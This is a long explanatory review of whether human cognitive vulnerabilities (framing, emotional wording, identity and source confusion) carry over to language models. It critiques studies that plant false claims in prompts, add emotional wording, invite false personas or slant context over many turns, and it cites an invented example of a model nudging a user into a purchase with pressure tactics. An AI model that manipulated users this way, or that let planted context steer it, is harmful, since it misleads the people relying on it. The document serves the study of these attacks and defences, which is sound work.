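# Do human cognitive vulnerabilities carry over to language models? Framing, emotion, identity and source confusion

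## Cognitive security in people and what it means for a weakness to carry over

Cognitive security is the study of how someone can manipulate the reasoning of people or machines, and of how to protect it. The field first focused on human targets such as voters, soldiers and office workers. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a cunningly worded question or a false claim in the material they are given can make their answers worse too.

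An ordinary gift card scam shows what cognitive security is about. An employee gets a text message from someone who claims to be her boss and asks her, as an "urgent favor", to buy gift cards and send the numbers on the back. A consumer notice from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes this scheme and advises workers to check with the boss first, through a number or address they already know to be real. The scammer relies on haste and on the employee's habit of doing what managers ask, so he doesn't need to break into a computer. Military Consumer, a US government site, explains that scammers claim urgency so that the target has no time to think or to talk to the actual boss.

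Deference to authority also appears in field data. In the experiment reported in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (2018), 62,000 employees received nine simulated fraudulent emails over six weeks, and they were more likely to click the suspicious link when an email carried signs of authority. Because there were only nine emails, other differences between them may explain part of the result. The FBI's complaint center, IC3, lists $3 billion in losses for 2025 from business email compromise, the wider family of frauds in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers.

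A cognitive vulnerability is a systematic tendency to err that someone else can exploit, or that ordinary wording can trigger. It often comes from a useful habit rather than a defect. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, an online catalogue of manipulation techniques, defines vulnerabilities as "potentialities for misuse" and gives the example of reciprocity. Returning favours helps hold societies together, but a con artist can abuse the custom by giving a small gift before asking for something in return. The habit of doing what one's manager asks can also be exploited, although doing so is nearly always right.

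### Protecting people and protecting models

Most writers use "cognitive security" to mean the protection of people. *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital Era* defines it as a state and a process in which malign influence cannot alter human cognition. In *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026) wanted a definition they could measure. They proposed the degree to which people rely on true and constructive information, over any other kind, when they judge and decide. They included "constructive" because a true statement can also mislead. They look at whether a person judges a claim to be true, what she then does, and whether she passes the claim on. These outcomes don't always match, since people sometimes share a claim they rate as probably false.

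This first use of the term covers language models as a hazard to their users. *CogSLLaM* (Mator, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a possible source of manipulation, intended or not. It gives an invented example in which a model recommends a premium security plan, saying that "most people" in the user's position choose it and that delay could leave the user exposed. Such an answer can push the user towards a purchase without stating anything false.

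The second use concerns the model's own reasoning. Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, imagines a system that analyses market data for investment decisions. An adversary feeds it slanted information over many exchanges, plants false claims in its material, or adds emotional wording. The system still runs normally by every technical measure, but its recommendations shift towards what the adversary wants. A definition by Ask and colleagues (2025), quoted by Allred and colleagues, covers both uses: "trusted boundaries protecting cognitive assets" against unauthorized influence or access.

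The gift-card message is an example of either use, depending on whether it reaches the employee or an AI assistant that handles her mail and can make purchases. If both fall for it, saying that they have the same weakness can go well beyond the evidence.

### Four weaknesses

A framing effect is a change in choice or judgment caused by describing the same facts differently. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988), consumers rated ground beef labeled "75% lean" better than the same beef labeled "25% fat". Gain-loss framing contrasts a description of what is kept or saved with a description of what is lost. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (2023) lists framing among the biases that the writer of a fraudulent email can use to distort a reader's sense of risk.

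Emotional framing means stating the same decision-relevant facts in emotionally charged rather than neutral words. *Emotional and Deliberative Reactions to a Public Crisis* (Sinaceur, Heath and Cole, 2005) studied the French crisis over a cattle disease. People ate less beef in the months after many newspaper articles called the disease "Mad Cow", but articles that used its scientific names had no such effect.

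Identity confusion is a mistake about who one is or what role one has. For example, a medical trainee whose patients keep calling them "doctor" may start giving advice that only a qualified doctor should give. In models, the term also covers false statements about their origin, such as claiming that another company made them. The comparison with people is weak here, because healthy adults rarely make that kind of mistake.

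Source confusion means attributing information to the wrong origin, or accepting it without regard to its origin. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Memory Construction Errors* describes the case of Donald Thompson, a psychologist whom police questioned about a rape because he closely matched the victim's memory of her attacker. The victim had been watching Thompson give a live television interview just before the attack, and had confused her memory of his face with that of the rapist. The employee who mistakes a stranger's text for her manager's makes a related error, but about a message in front of her rather than a memory.

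Allred and colleagues offer a mathematical way to describe what regard for a source amounts to. They use Bayes' rule, under which a person starts with some degree of belief in each possibility (the prior) and revises it by how well the new message fits each one (the likelihood):

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

A message from a source that the person has discredited is given a flat likelihood, meaning one that is equal for every possibility. The posterior then equals the prior, so reading the message doesn't change the person's belief. In these terms, one form of source confusion is a failure to flatten the likelihood, in which the person has good reason to discount a message but their belief changes anyway.

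### How a language model learns and what it reads

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a large amount of writing, most of it by people. They have it repeatedly predict the next word or fragment of a word, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, after each error. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its grammar, much of its factual knowledge and the patterns of human argument. Human writing also contains human mistakes, which is one reason to expect some of them to appear in models.

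A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant, since it may answer a question with more, similar questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen material, such as sample conversations. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs, a second program (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Raters can favour an answer for being agreeable as well as for being right, and the model can learn both preferences.

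When someone uses the finished model, its weights normally stay fixed, so any information specific to that use must be in the context window, the text the model can read while it writes its answer. This includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or web pages, and the model's own earlier replies. The window has a limited size, and a model may use its contents unevenly. According to Mator and colleagues, known problems with machine-written summaries include losing a long document's overall structure and the links between its parts.

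All of this arrives as one stream. Developers separate the parts with role labels, which show whether text comes from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, a tool or the model itself. An email that the assistant fetches would usually sit under a tool label, even if it opens with a claim to be from the boss. But the labels are also just input. The model has learned in training to give the labelled parts different weight, but it isn't guaranteed to do so when the wording inside a part is insistent enough. A person can recognise her manager's voice or go and ask, but the assistant has only the labels and the text unless the developer has given it some way to check.

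A conversational model answers directly, while a reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before answering, commonly on tasks with checkable solutions such as mathematics and programming. The model produces this working as text and processes it as input as it continues, so an early mistake can lead to a wrong answer, but rechecking can correct it. Many current models can work either way, depending on a setting, so an experimental result for one setting may not hold for the other.

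### Three strengths of "carry over"

The weakest claim is that a model makes the same error as people. To support it, a researcher must give the model two prompts that differ only in the feature under study, such as "75% lean" and "25% fat", and show that its answers differ in the same direction as people's. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the researcher has to run each prompt many times. The two prompts must also convey the same information, because if one conveys more, a different answer may be reasonable.

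A stronger claim is that the error appears under the same conditions and at a similar size. This is harder to test with the beef study, because Levin and Gaeth found that the label's effect shrank once consumers had tasted the meat. A model cannot taste, so an experimenter would have to supply a substitute, perhaps a written tasting report, and argue that it is a fair one. The effect of repetition is easier to test. People rate a statement as truer the more often they have met it (the illusory truth effect), and the rise is steep at first and then flattens, roughly like a logarithm. A model whose belief rose by the same amount with each repetition would also make this error, but its response to repetition would differ from people's.

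Even a matching pattern doesn't establish its cause. Allred and colleagues wrote a simulation that reproduced the repetition curve well, accounting for 86 percent of the variation in the human results (R² = 0.86). The simulation biased the evaluation of each statement towards "true" and started each repetition from the belief left by the previous one. Their account is therefore a candidate explanation of what people do, but a different process could produce much the same curve.

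The strongest claim, that the error has the same cause, therefore needs evidence of another kind. Someone must first know the cause in people, which is often in dispute, and must then find its counterpart in the model, change it, and watch the error change too. Much depends on how finely one describes a cause. Nobody expects to find neurons in a program, so at the finest grain the answer is always no, and at the coarsest ("both respond to wording") it is always yes. The claims worth testing lie in between. Levin and Gaeth explained their result by averaging, which in its simplest form looks like this:

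rating = (w₁ × label + w₂ × taste) / (w₁ + w₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights that a consumer gives to the two pieces of information. If "lean" is worth 8 points and "fat" 4, the ratings based on the label alone are 4 points apart. If the consumer also tastes the meat, and the taste is worth 6 points and has equal weight, the ratings become 7 and 5, which are 2 points apart. One could test for the same dilution in a language model by adding informative text step by step. Finding it would support the idea that the effect has a shared cause in how people and models combine information, though their reasons for valuing "lean" above "fat" could still differ.

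The gap is wider for emotional framing. In a laboratory study, Sinaceur and colleagues found that the name "Mad Cow" led people to choose based only on their emotional reactions, while scientific names led them to consider their own estimates of probability. A model might also advise against beef more strongly when it reads "Mad Cow", but only because those words appeared near alarmed sentences about beef in its training text. To show that the human cause also operates in the model, a researcher would have to identify something inside the model that plays the role of the emotional reaction, suppress it, and see the model base its advice on the probabilities again.

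People and models can make the same mistake through quite different processes, so a shared mistake is not enough to show that they process information similarly. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy describes a graphic painted on a stop sign that can make a vision program report a sports ball but does not fool human drivers. A perspective painting of a child chasing a ball into the street, however, may deceive both. The taxonomy attributes this second case to similar information processing in the two, which may be true, but the shared mistake is the only evidence it gives.

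A made-up case, built on Thompson's, shows how a model can match people on the error and fail on the cause. Give a model a transcript of a television interview, with the guest's face described, followed by a witness statement that describes the attacker only vaguely. Then ask what the attacker looked like. Suppose that it answers with the guest's features. As an error this is the victim's own: a face from the broadcast has ended up at the crime. But she had to rely on memory, and what failed was her memory of where she had seen the face. In the model's case both documents are still in the context window, word for word, under their headings. Whatever went wrong lay in how it used text that it still had. A recording of the broadcast might have put the victim right, and the model had the equivalent all along. (The comparison would be closer for something the model picked up in pretraining, since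 it often cannot trace such a fact to the document it came from.)

Researchers who test models on human weaknesses do not all claim a common cause. Aydin (2025), in *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, pairs seven weaknesses in models with human counterparts but calls the analogies "behavioral rather than mechanistic", so the paper makes a claim of the first strength and not the third. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and proposes that irrelevant material in the context window leaves an "attentional residue" that biases later answers. According to the paper, this residue explains both why models repeat planted claims and why emotional wording sways them. The human explanations above treat these as separate effects, attributing the first to memory for where information came from and the second to emotion. The proposal could be tested by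 comparing a dull, irrelevant paragraph with an alarming one of the same length. If residue fully explains both effects, the two paragraphs should do about as much damage, whereas clearly more damage from the alarming one would mean that emotional content must have an additional effect.

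## A study that tested seven weaknesses in models and a training lesson in people

In two 2025 preprints, Aydin, an independent researcher working alone, tested the same advice on people and on language models. The advice, "Think First, Verify Always", is to reason about a request before acting on it and to check important information against an independent source. People received it as a three-minute lesson, and models received it as a guardrail, an instruction added to the prompt to prevent a particular error. The lesson raised people's scores on a security quiz, while the guardrails reduced some errors in the models and made others more common. Aydin concludes that people improve consistently and that models vary widely in how they react. This contrast is hard to interpret because the two experiments measured such different things, but the results for the models are interesting on their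 own.

### The lesson and the quiz

Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, recruited 151 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned 76 of them to the new lesson. It told them to pause when a request is urgent, confirm it through another channel (for example, by phone if it came by email), compare important claims with a different source, think about privacy and consent, and keep a record of what they had checked. The other 75 read a conventional lesson of the same length on software updates, passwords, backups, network settings and phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to make people click a link or give away information. The conventional lesson listed urgent requests among the warning signs of phishing, so the control group had also just read something useful for the quiz.

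Everyone then answered the same 18 questions. The group with the new lesson got 65.3 percent right and the control group 57.4 percent, a gap of 7.9 percentage points. If the two lessons worked equally well, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 17 times in 10,000 (p = 0.0017). The questions covered the five principles that the new lesson taught:

| Principle | Questions | New lesson | Conventional lesson | p |
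|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 8 | 62.0% | 57.8% | 0.17 |
| Integrity | 5 | 54.4% | 43.4% | 0.001 |
| Judgment | 3 | 84.7% | 76.0% | 0.064 |
| Ethical responsibility | 1 | 52.0% | 36.0% | 0.046 |
| Transparency | 1 | 84.2% | 81.3% | 0.64 |

The evidence is strongest for integrity, where each question showed a claim beside an image of its source. In one, the claim mentioned an annual list of 50 women in AI ethics, while the source gave the number as 100. About 51 percent of the new-lesson group answered correctly, against 37 percent of the control group. The awareness questions showed only news-like statements, such as a report that NASA had found liquid water on Pluto. Advice to verify may have helped more with integrity because people could check the claim against the source on the screen, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

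Aydin highlights a 44 percent gain in ethical responsibility. That figure is relative (52 is 44 percent more than 36) and comes from a single question about what a company should do with the names of eight employees whom an AI tool had flagged as likely to click on phishing emails. The whole gain amounts to about a dozen people answering differently. Because the study tested five domains, a p-value of 0.046 in one of them is weak evidence.

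The judgment questions included a version of the gift card scam, an email from a Gmail address in which the "CEO" asks for Amazon gift cards. About 80 percent of the new-lesson group chose to check with the CEO in person or through official channels, compared with 65 percent of the control group. But the lesson had recommended more or less this a few minutes earlier, so people who answered correctly may only have remembered the advice. Aydin acknowledges that the quiz, taken right after the lesson, recorded what people said they would do and can't show what they would do later at work.

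### Training employees in the field

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, which measured behaviour at work. It covered eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre, with more than 19,500 employees. The centre randomly divided its staff into five groups and sent each person one fake email a month, using ten different emails in all. Clicking the link counted as a failure. In four groups, anyone who clicked landed on a training page, which was either interactive or static and gave either general tips or advice about the email they had fallen for. In the control group, the link led to an error message.

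Employees in the training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average. After adjusting for the choice of email and other factors, the researchers estimated a relative reduction of 9.5 percent. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8 percent. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had finished their required annual security course and how often they clicked.

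The quiz counted correct answers and the field trial counted clicks, so 7.9 points and 1.7 points aren't directly comparable. Comparing relative reductions in error is somewhat fairer. Wrong answers in the quiz fell from 42.6 to 34.7 percent, a reduction of about 19 percent, which is roughly twice the relative reduction in the field trial.

A quiz should show a larger gain than the hospital's exercises. Everyone in Aydin's new-lesson group received the lesson, whereas the hospital's staff saw a training page only after clicking, and about 10 percent of them did so in a typical exercise. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People taking a quiz also know they are being tested, and they answer while the lesson is fresh. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which gains on security quizzes disappeared within one to five months. The quiz result is therefore probably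 an upper estimate of how much a three-minute lesson would help a busy employee reading email.

### Seven weaknesses and their measures

The experiment on models tests for seven weaknesses, which Aydin calls CCS-7, after "Cognitive Cybersecurity Suite". Each has a counterpart in human psychology and its own measure.

| Name in CCS-7 | Error in the model | Human counterpart | Measure | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
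| Authority hallucination | Invents citations or credentials | Confabulation, the sincere filling of gaps in memory with invention | Share of cited article identifiers (DOIs) that exist | 1,890 |
| Context poisoning | Drifts towards a view as biased messages accumulate | Anchoring and gradual change of belief | Slope of a stance score and change in sentiment over ten turns | 630 |
| Goal misalignment loops | Satisfies neither of two conflicting instructions | Settling for "good enough" when aims conflict | Percentage deviation from a preset target | 1,890 |
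| Identity or role confusion | Takes on an inappropriate persona or credentials | Growing into an assigned role | Composite score for how the model identifies itself | 2,100 |
| Memory or source interference | Treats a planted false claim as fact | False memories | Share of planted claims that the answer repeats | 3,150 |
| Cognitive-load overflow | Buries key points in wordy or irrelevant text | Worse performance under too much information | Word count, density of usable advice, readability | 630 |
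| Attention hijacking | Changes its recommendation because of emotional wording | Emotion overriding analysis | Change in the frequency of emotional words | 1,890 |

The models were GPT-4.1-nano, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Saba, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 2 9B and Kimi K2. Several were small even for 2025, and all are well behind the best models of autumn 2026.

For most weaknesses, Aydin tested three conditions: a neutral prompt, an attack prompt written to trigger the error, and the same attack with a guardrail in front of it. In the identity test, some prompts had one version and others had two. Aydin ran each version 30 times on each model, for a total of 12,180 runs. The planted-claims test accounted for 3,150 of these (5 topics × 3 conditions × 30 repetitions × 7 models).

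The large total can make the study look broader than it is. Thirty repetitions of the same five topics show quite reliably how a model handles those five, but are much weaker evidence of how it handles planted claims in general. Aydin's very small p-values don't remove this doubt, because they come largely from the repetitions.

### The mitigation rate

To express how well a guardrail works, Aydin calculates a mitigation rate:

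mitigation rate = 1 − (error rate with the guardrail / error rate without it)

A rate of 1 means the guardrail removed the error completely, and 0 means it made no difference. A negative rate means the error became more common, which Aydin calls backfire. Under attack, GPT-4.1-nano adopted the planted false claims 56.7 percent of the time without the guardrail and 78.7 percent of the time with it. The rate is therefore 1 − (78.7 / 56.7), or about −0.39. The guardrail made the error 39 percent more common, an increase of 22 percentage points.

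The scale is lopsided because a rate can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. A rise in errors from 2 to 6 percent gives −2, even though 94 percent of answers still don't contain the error, while a rise from 50 to 90 percent gives only −0.8. The lowest value in Aydin's results is −2.71, for Kimi K2 in a scenario with conflicting goals. The paper's conclusion omits this value and gives the largest increase in errors as 135 percent. Readers need both error rates to tell whether a figure like −2.71 reflects a serious failure or a small change in a rare one.

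### What the guardrails did

The results for the three weaknesses closest to the questions of identity, source and emotion differ sharply:

| Model | Identity confusion | Source interference | Emotional framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.95 | −0.39 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.99 | −0.15 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Saba | 0.96 | −1.35 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
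| Kimi K2 | 1.00 | −0.38 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | −0.42 | 0.76 |

Identity confusion nearly vanished in every model, but this is weak evidence that the guardrail works, because it instructed the model to state its true role, which is almost exactly what the test scored. There was also less error to remove. Aydin's follow-up paper on risk assessment, which reanalyses the same runs, puts the median success rate of the identity attacks at about 22 percent, the lowest of the seven. The test covers prompts that invite a model to take on a role. Separate experiments would be needed to find out whether models get their own identity wrong without such an invitation.

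The guardrail made six of the seven models worse at handling planted false claims and left Gemma 2 unchanged. One such claim was that "SHA-256 has been proven reversible". SHA-256 is a standard method for computing a file's digital fingerprint, designed so that nobody could work back from the fingerprint to the file. A model that accepts the claim might give bad advice about storing passwords.

Mistral Saba had the worst result, with an error rate that more than doubled, but Aydin reports the figures inconsistently. In some places the rise is from 30.3 to 71.2 percent, which gives a mitigation rate of −1.35. Elsewhere it is from 40 to 88 percent, which gives −1.20, although the paper prints −1.35 there too. Each model had 150 runs per condition, and 40 and 88 percent of 150 are whole numbers (60 and 132), while 30.3 and 71.2 percent are not. The figures of 40 and 88 percent are therefore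 more likely to be correct, provided that each run was scored simply as right or wrong.

The results for emotional framing range from 0.96 for Kimi K2 to −0.70 for Mistral Saba, but the measure is poor. Aydin defines the weakness as giving different recommendations for logically identical scenarios, but scores it by counting emotional words. If a frightened user asks whether to sell an investment, one model might acknowledge the fear at length and still give the advice it would give a calm user. Another might recommend a panicked sale in unemotional language. The first would score worse, although emotion changed only the second model's advice. Kimi K2's 0.96 is evidence that the guardrail made its language less emotional, but researchers would have to record its decisions to find out whether emotional wording changes them.

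The follow-up shows how much the results depend on scoring. The median mitigation rate across the seven models, calculated from the original results, is 0.21 for emotional framing and 0.58 for invented citations. Aydin's recalculated medians are 0.02 and 0.00. For citations, the follow-up counts refusals separately from false citations, so a model no longer gets credit for declining to answer. That seems to underrate the guardrail, because one prompt asked for literature on "cybersecurity protein quantum therapy", a field that doesn't exist, and declining is the right response. For planted claims, however, the median changes only from −0.38 to −0.32, so the backfire doesn't depend on this change in method.

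Context poisoning shows the same sensitivity. The original paper calls it resistant to guardrails because most of the mitigation rates for it are close to zero. But the follow-up reports that the average drift in the models' stance was also near zero, which would leave a guardrail little to correct. When the follow-up applies a threshold to the drift, however, it counts the attack as successful in 87 percent of runs for the median model.

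### Why an instruction to verify might backfire

Aydin's explanation is that some guardrails require a check that the model can't make. In the test of planted claims, the model must verify facts, but the prompt contains the falsehood and the model can't consult anything else. Aydin suggests that the model then treats everything in the prompt as more credible. A model asked to state its true role needs no outside information, which would explain why the same general advice worked for identity but failed for planted claims.

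Aydin offers this as a hypothesis, and it fits the other results less well. The paper counts emotional framing among the tasks that need outside verification, but a model can compare two scenarios with the same facts without looking anything up. Gemma 2 had no more access to outside sources than the other models, and its error rate didn't rise. A model also has some way to check a claim about SHA-256, because its training text will have included a good deal about it.

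The wording of the guardrail could also have caused the backfire. Aydin describes it in two conflicting ways. In describing the method, Aydin calls it a reminder that basic facts of cryptography don't change with context, but in explaining the backfire, Aydin calls it an instruction to "verify facts against context". Read literally, that instruction makes the prompt the standard of truth, so a model that obeys it will confirm any claim planted there. If that was the wording, the models may have correctly followed a bad instruction. Aydin tried only one wording per weakness and lists this as a limitation. Testing a few alternatives, such as "ignore claims in the prompt that contradict what you know", would do much to separate the two explanations.

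Some of the backfire may also come from the scoring. The measure is the share of planted claims that the model "echoed", and a model can echo a claim in order to reject it. An answer that begins "The claim that SHA-256 is reversible is false" contains the planted words. An instruction to verify would naturally make models discuss the claim more often, and the paper doesn't describe a step that separates rejection from acceptance. Aydin has published the code and all the run logs, so other researchers can check how often rejections were counted as echoes. They could also repeat the test with a search tool. If Aydin's explanation is right, the backfire should shrink once the model can verify the claim.

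### From the quiz to the models

Aydin describes the trial as a human benchmark for the experiment on models, but the quiz didn't measure the seven weaknesses. Nobody tested whether the participants invented citations, took on false roles or drifted in their views over ten turns of conversation, so there are no human error rates to compare with the models'. The treatments also differed. People read one general lesson and then answered 18 questions, while each model received a guardrail written for the specific error, immediately before the prompt meant to trigger it.

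Aydin's later descriptions of the trial make the match seem closer than it was. In the paper on models, Aydin supports the result on identity confusion by crediting the lesson with reducing "misidentification errors" by 7.9 percent. The trial had no such result. Its 7.9-point gain was on the whole quiz, which had no questions about who or what the participant was. In the follow-up, Aydin describes the trial as a measure of "susceptibility to AI-mediated influence", which is generous for a quiz about news items, emails and office policy.

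The claim that people improve consistently while models sometimes get worse is also doubtful. The gain on the quiz had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 in only two of the five domains, and field studies have found signs that training can backfire in people. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier randomized trial by Lain and colleagues with 14,000 corporate employees, in which those who received training failed more phishing tests than those who received none. In Ho and colleagues' own data, each additional static training page that an employee completed was associated with 18.5 percent higher odds of failing a later test. Selection may partly explain this, because only people who keep clicking can complete several pages. Employees who completed interactive training had 19 percent lower odds of failing than those who received it but didn't complete it, though they may have been more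 careful to begin with.

The advice to verify suited the quiz better than the model test. In the quiz's integrity questions, where the evidence of a gain was strongest, people could check the claim against a source on the screen. In the test of planted claims, the model's only source was the one that contained the falsehood. Checking a claim against the material at hand is a good strategy for the first task and a bad one for the second, whether a person or a model does it. The tasks alone could therefore explain why people gained and models lost, even if both handle claims the same way.

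Aydin claims only that the same errors appear in people and models, not that the errors have the same mechanism in both. The evidence for each error in people comes from earlier psychology research, not from the trial. A direct test would give people and models the same planted claim, with and without the same instruction to verify it, and then ask for a decision that depends on whether the claim is true. Half of each group would also get a reliable source. If people who had only the forged material did worse when told to verify the claim, they would share this weakness with the models.

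## Choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble under gain and loss wording

The best-known framing effect concerns an imaginary epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between Program A, which would save 200 people, and Program B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose Program A.

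Other students read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under the sure program, 400 people would die. Under the gamble, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the sure program.

The two versions seem to state the same facts, since if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600), so a person could reasonably prefer either program. Preferring the sure program in one version and the gamble in the other is much harder to justify, yet the share choosing the sure program differed by 50 percentage points between the two wordings. The same article reports similar reversals in choices about money, both hypothetical and real.

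Psychologists call this risky-choice framing. It differs from the framing in Levin and Gaeth's beef-label study, where consumers rated a single product instead of choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble.

### Prospect theory's explanation

Kahneman and Tversky explained such choices with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and the wording can set that point. "200 people will be saved" suggests starting from 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "400 people will die" suggests starting from everyone alive, so every death is a loss.

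The theory then assumes that each additional life, or dollar, matters a little less than the one before. The step from 0 to 100 lives saved feels larger than the step from 500 to 600, and the same holds for deaths. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, give a standard formula for the subjective value v of an outcome x:

v(x) = x^σ for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses

When σ is below 1, sensitivity diminishes as described. When λ is above 1, a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. With σ = 0.8 and λ = 1, chosen only for illustration, the disease problem works out like this:

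| Wording | Sure program | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.8 ≈ 69 | 1/3 × 600^0.8 ≈ 56 | Sure program |
| Deaths | −(400^0.8) ≈ −121 | −2/3 × 600^0.8 ≈ −111 | Gamble |

The preference flips although the facts haven't changed, because the curve makes 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400. People often summarise prospect theory as "losses hurt more than gains please", but that doesn't cause the flip. Doubling λ would double both numbers in the bottom row and leave the gamble ahead.

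Prospect theory also replaces stated probabilities with decision weights, because people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The usual formula for these weights has a parameter, γ. If γ is 0.8, a two-in-three chance gets a weight of about 0.61 and a one-in-three chance about 0.35. The gamble's value is then about −103 in the deaths version, which makes it even more attractive than before, and about 59 in the lives-saved version, where the sure program still has the higher value.

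### The size of the human effect and the "at least" objection

The 50-point shift comes from one problem and one population of students. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, note that Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of many framing studies found a reliable effect whose size depended on the design of the task. The 50-point figure is therefore a poor benchmark for a model that has answered a different problem. To compare effect sizes, researchers need to give people and models the same problem.

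The psychologist David Mandel objects that the two versions may not state the same facts. In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least" that number. Someone who says she has twenty dollars isn't lying if she has twenty-five. A reader who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 has a good reason to choose the sure program, since it may save more people than the gamble does on average. If the same reader takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the sure program may save fewer people than the gamble does on average, so the gamble looks better. The gamble's numbers can't be read this way, because there are only 600 people to save. Mandel's reading therefore predicts the reversal that Tversky and Kahneman found without assuming that people are irrational.

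One reply is that the problem describes the consequences as "the exact scientific estimate", which makes an "at least" reading unlikely, but a reader could still miss or ignore that phrase. A more direct reply is to write "exactly 200" and "exactly 400" and check whether the effect remains. If it does, the "at least" reading can't fully explain it.

An early test on a language model used that wording. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, gave a version of GPT-3 704 prompts based on the disease problem, varying the population, the odds and the order of the options. When the sure option saved less than half of the people, GPT-3 chose the gamble 11.3 percent of the time under "saved" and 60.0 percent under "die". When it saved more than half, GPT-3 mostly gambled under both wordings. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive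 psychology to understand GPT-3*, also found that the model's preferences between gambles depended on whether they involved gains or losses, but GPT-3 showed only three of the six biases they tested for. These results are old and provide little evidence about later models.

### Six models and seven information cards

Chandramouli and Gernand's study is more recent and more careful. In November 2026 they tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which were well behind the most capable models by then. They had every model answer without reasoning first, and collected 11,519 choices.

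They wrote four scenarios, each with 600 units at risk. In every case the safe option kept a third of them for certain, and the risky option kept either everything or nothing:

| Topic | Original wording | Chance that the gamble succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak (600 people) | Gain | 1 in 3 |
| Reserve fund ($600,000) | Gain | 10% to 50% |
| Storm and city equipment (600 units) | Loss | 1 in 3 |
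| Wildfire (600 hectares) | Loss | 10% to 50% |

With only these four scenarios, a model that gave more weight to people than to equipment could seem to react to the wording when it was reacting to the topic. The researchers therefore added a mirrored version of each, with the same facts in the opposite wording. For example, the outbreak also appeared as 400 certain deaths, and the storm as 200 units saved.

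The measure is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 100 percent of runs under gain wording and 38 percent under loss wording, a gap of 62 percentage points. Each share comes from 120 runs, 30 for each of the four topics.

Before choosing, a model could also open information cards. Each scenario had seven, covering cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who was affected. The researchers set the limit at zero, two, three or four cards, and the models nearly always opened as many as they could.

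| Model | Safe choices without cards (gain / loss) | Gap, 0 cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

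(Chandramouli and Gernand calculated the gaps before rounding, so some differ by a point from the percentages shown.)

Without cards, every model erred in the same direction as people, by 27 to 79 points. This is good evidence that the vulnerability carries over in the weakest sense, which is that models make the same error. The gap was at least 23 points in every model whether the researchers used only the original scenarios or only the mirrored ones, so the choice of topics didn't create it. The pattern is less human in other respects. In 1981, more than a quarter of the students gambled under gain wording, which described lives saved, but four of these models almost never did.

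The exact wording mattered too. Each original scenario had two paraphrases that kept the same numbers and frame. Across the three versions, the no-card gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A researcher who tested only one version could badly misjudge some models.

### Why the cards shrank the gap

In 17 of 18 cases, the same model's gap was smaller with cards than without them. The cards did several things at once, so this result doesn't establish that more information makes models less sensitive to wording.

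Some of the drop between zero and two cards may come from a change in the prompt format. A model without cards answered right after reading the scenario, while a model with cards first chose which ones to use and then answered in a second turn.

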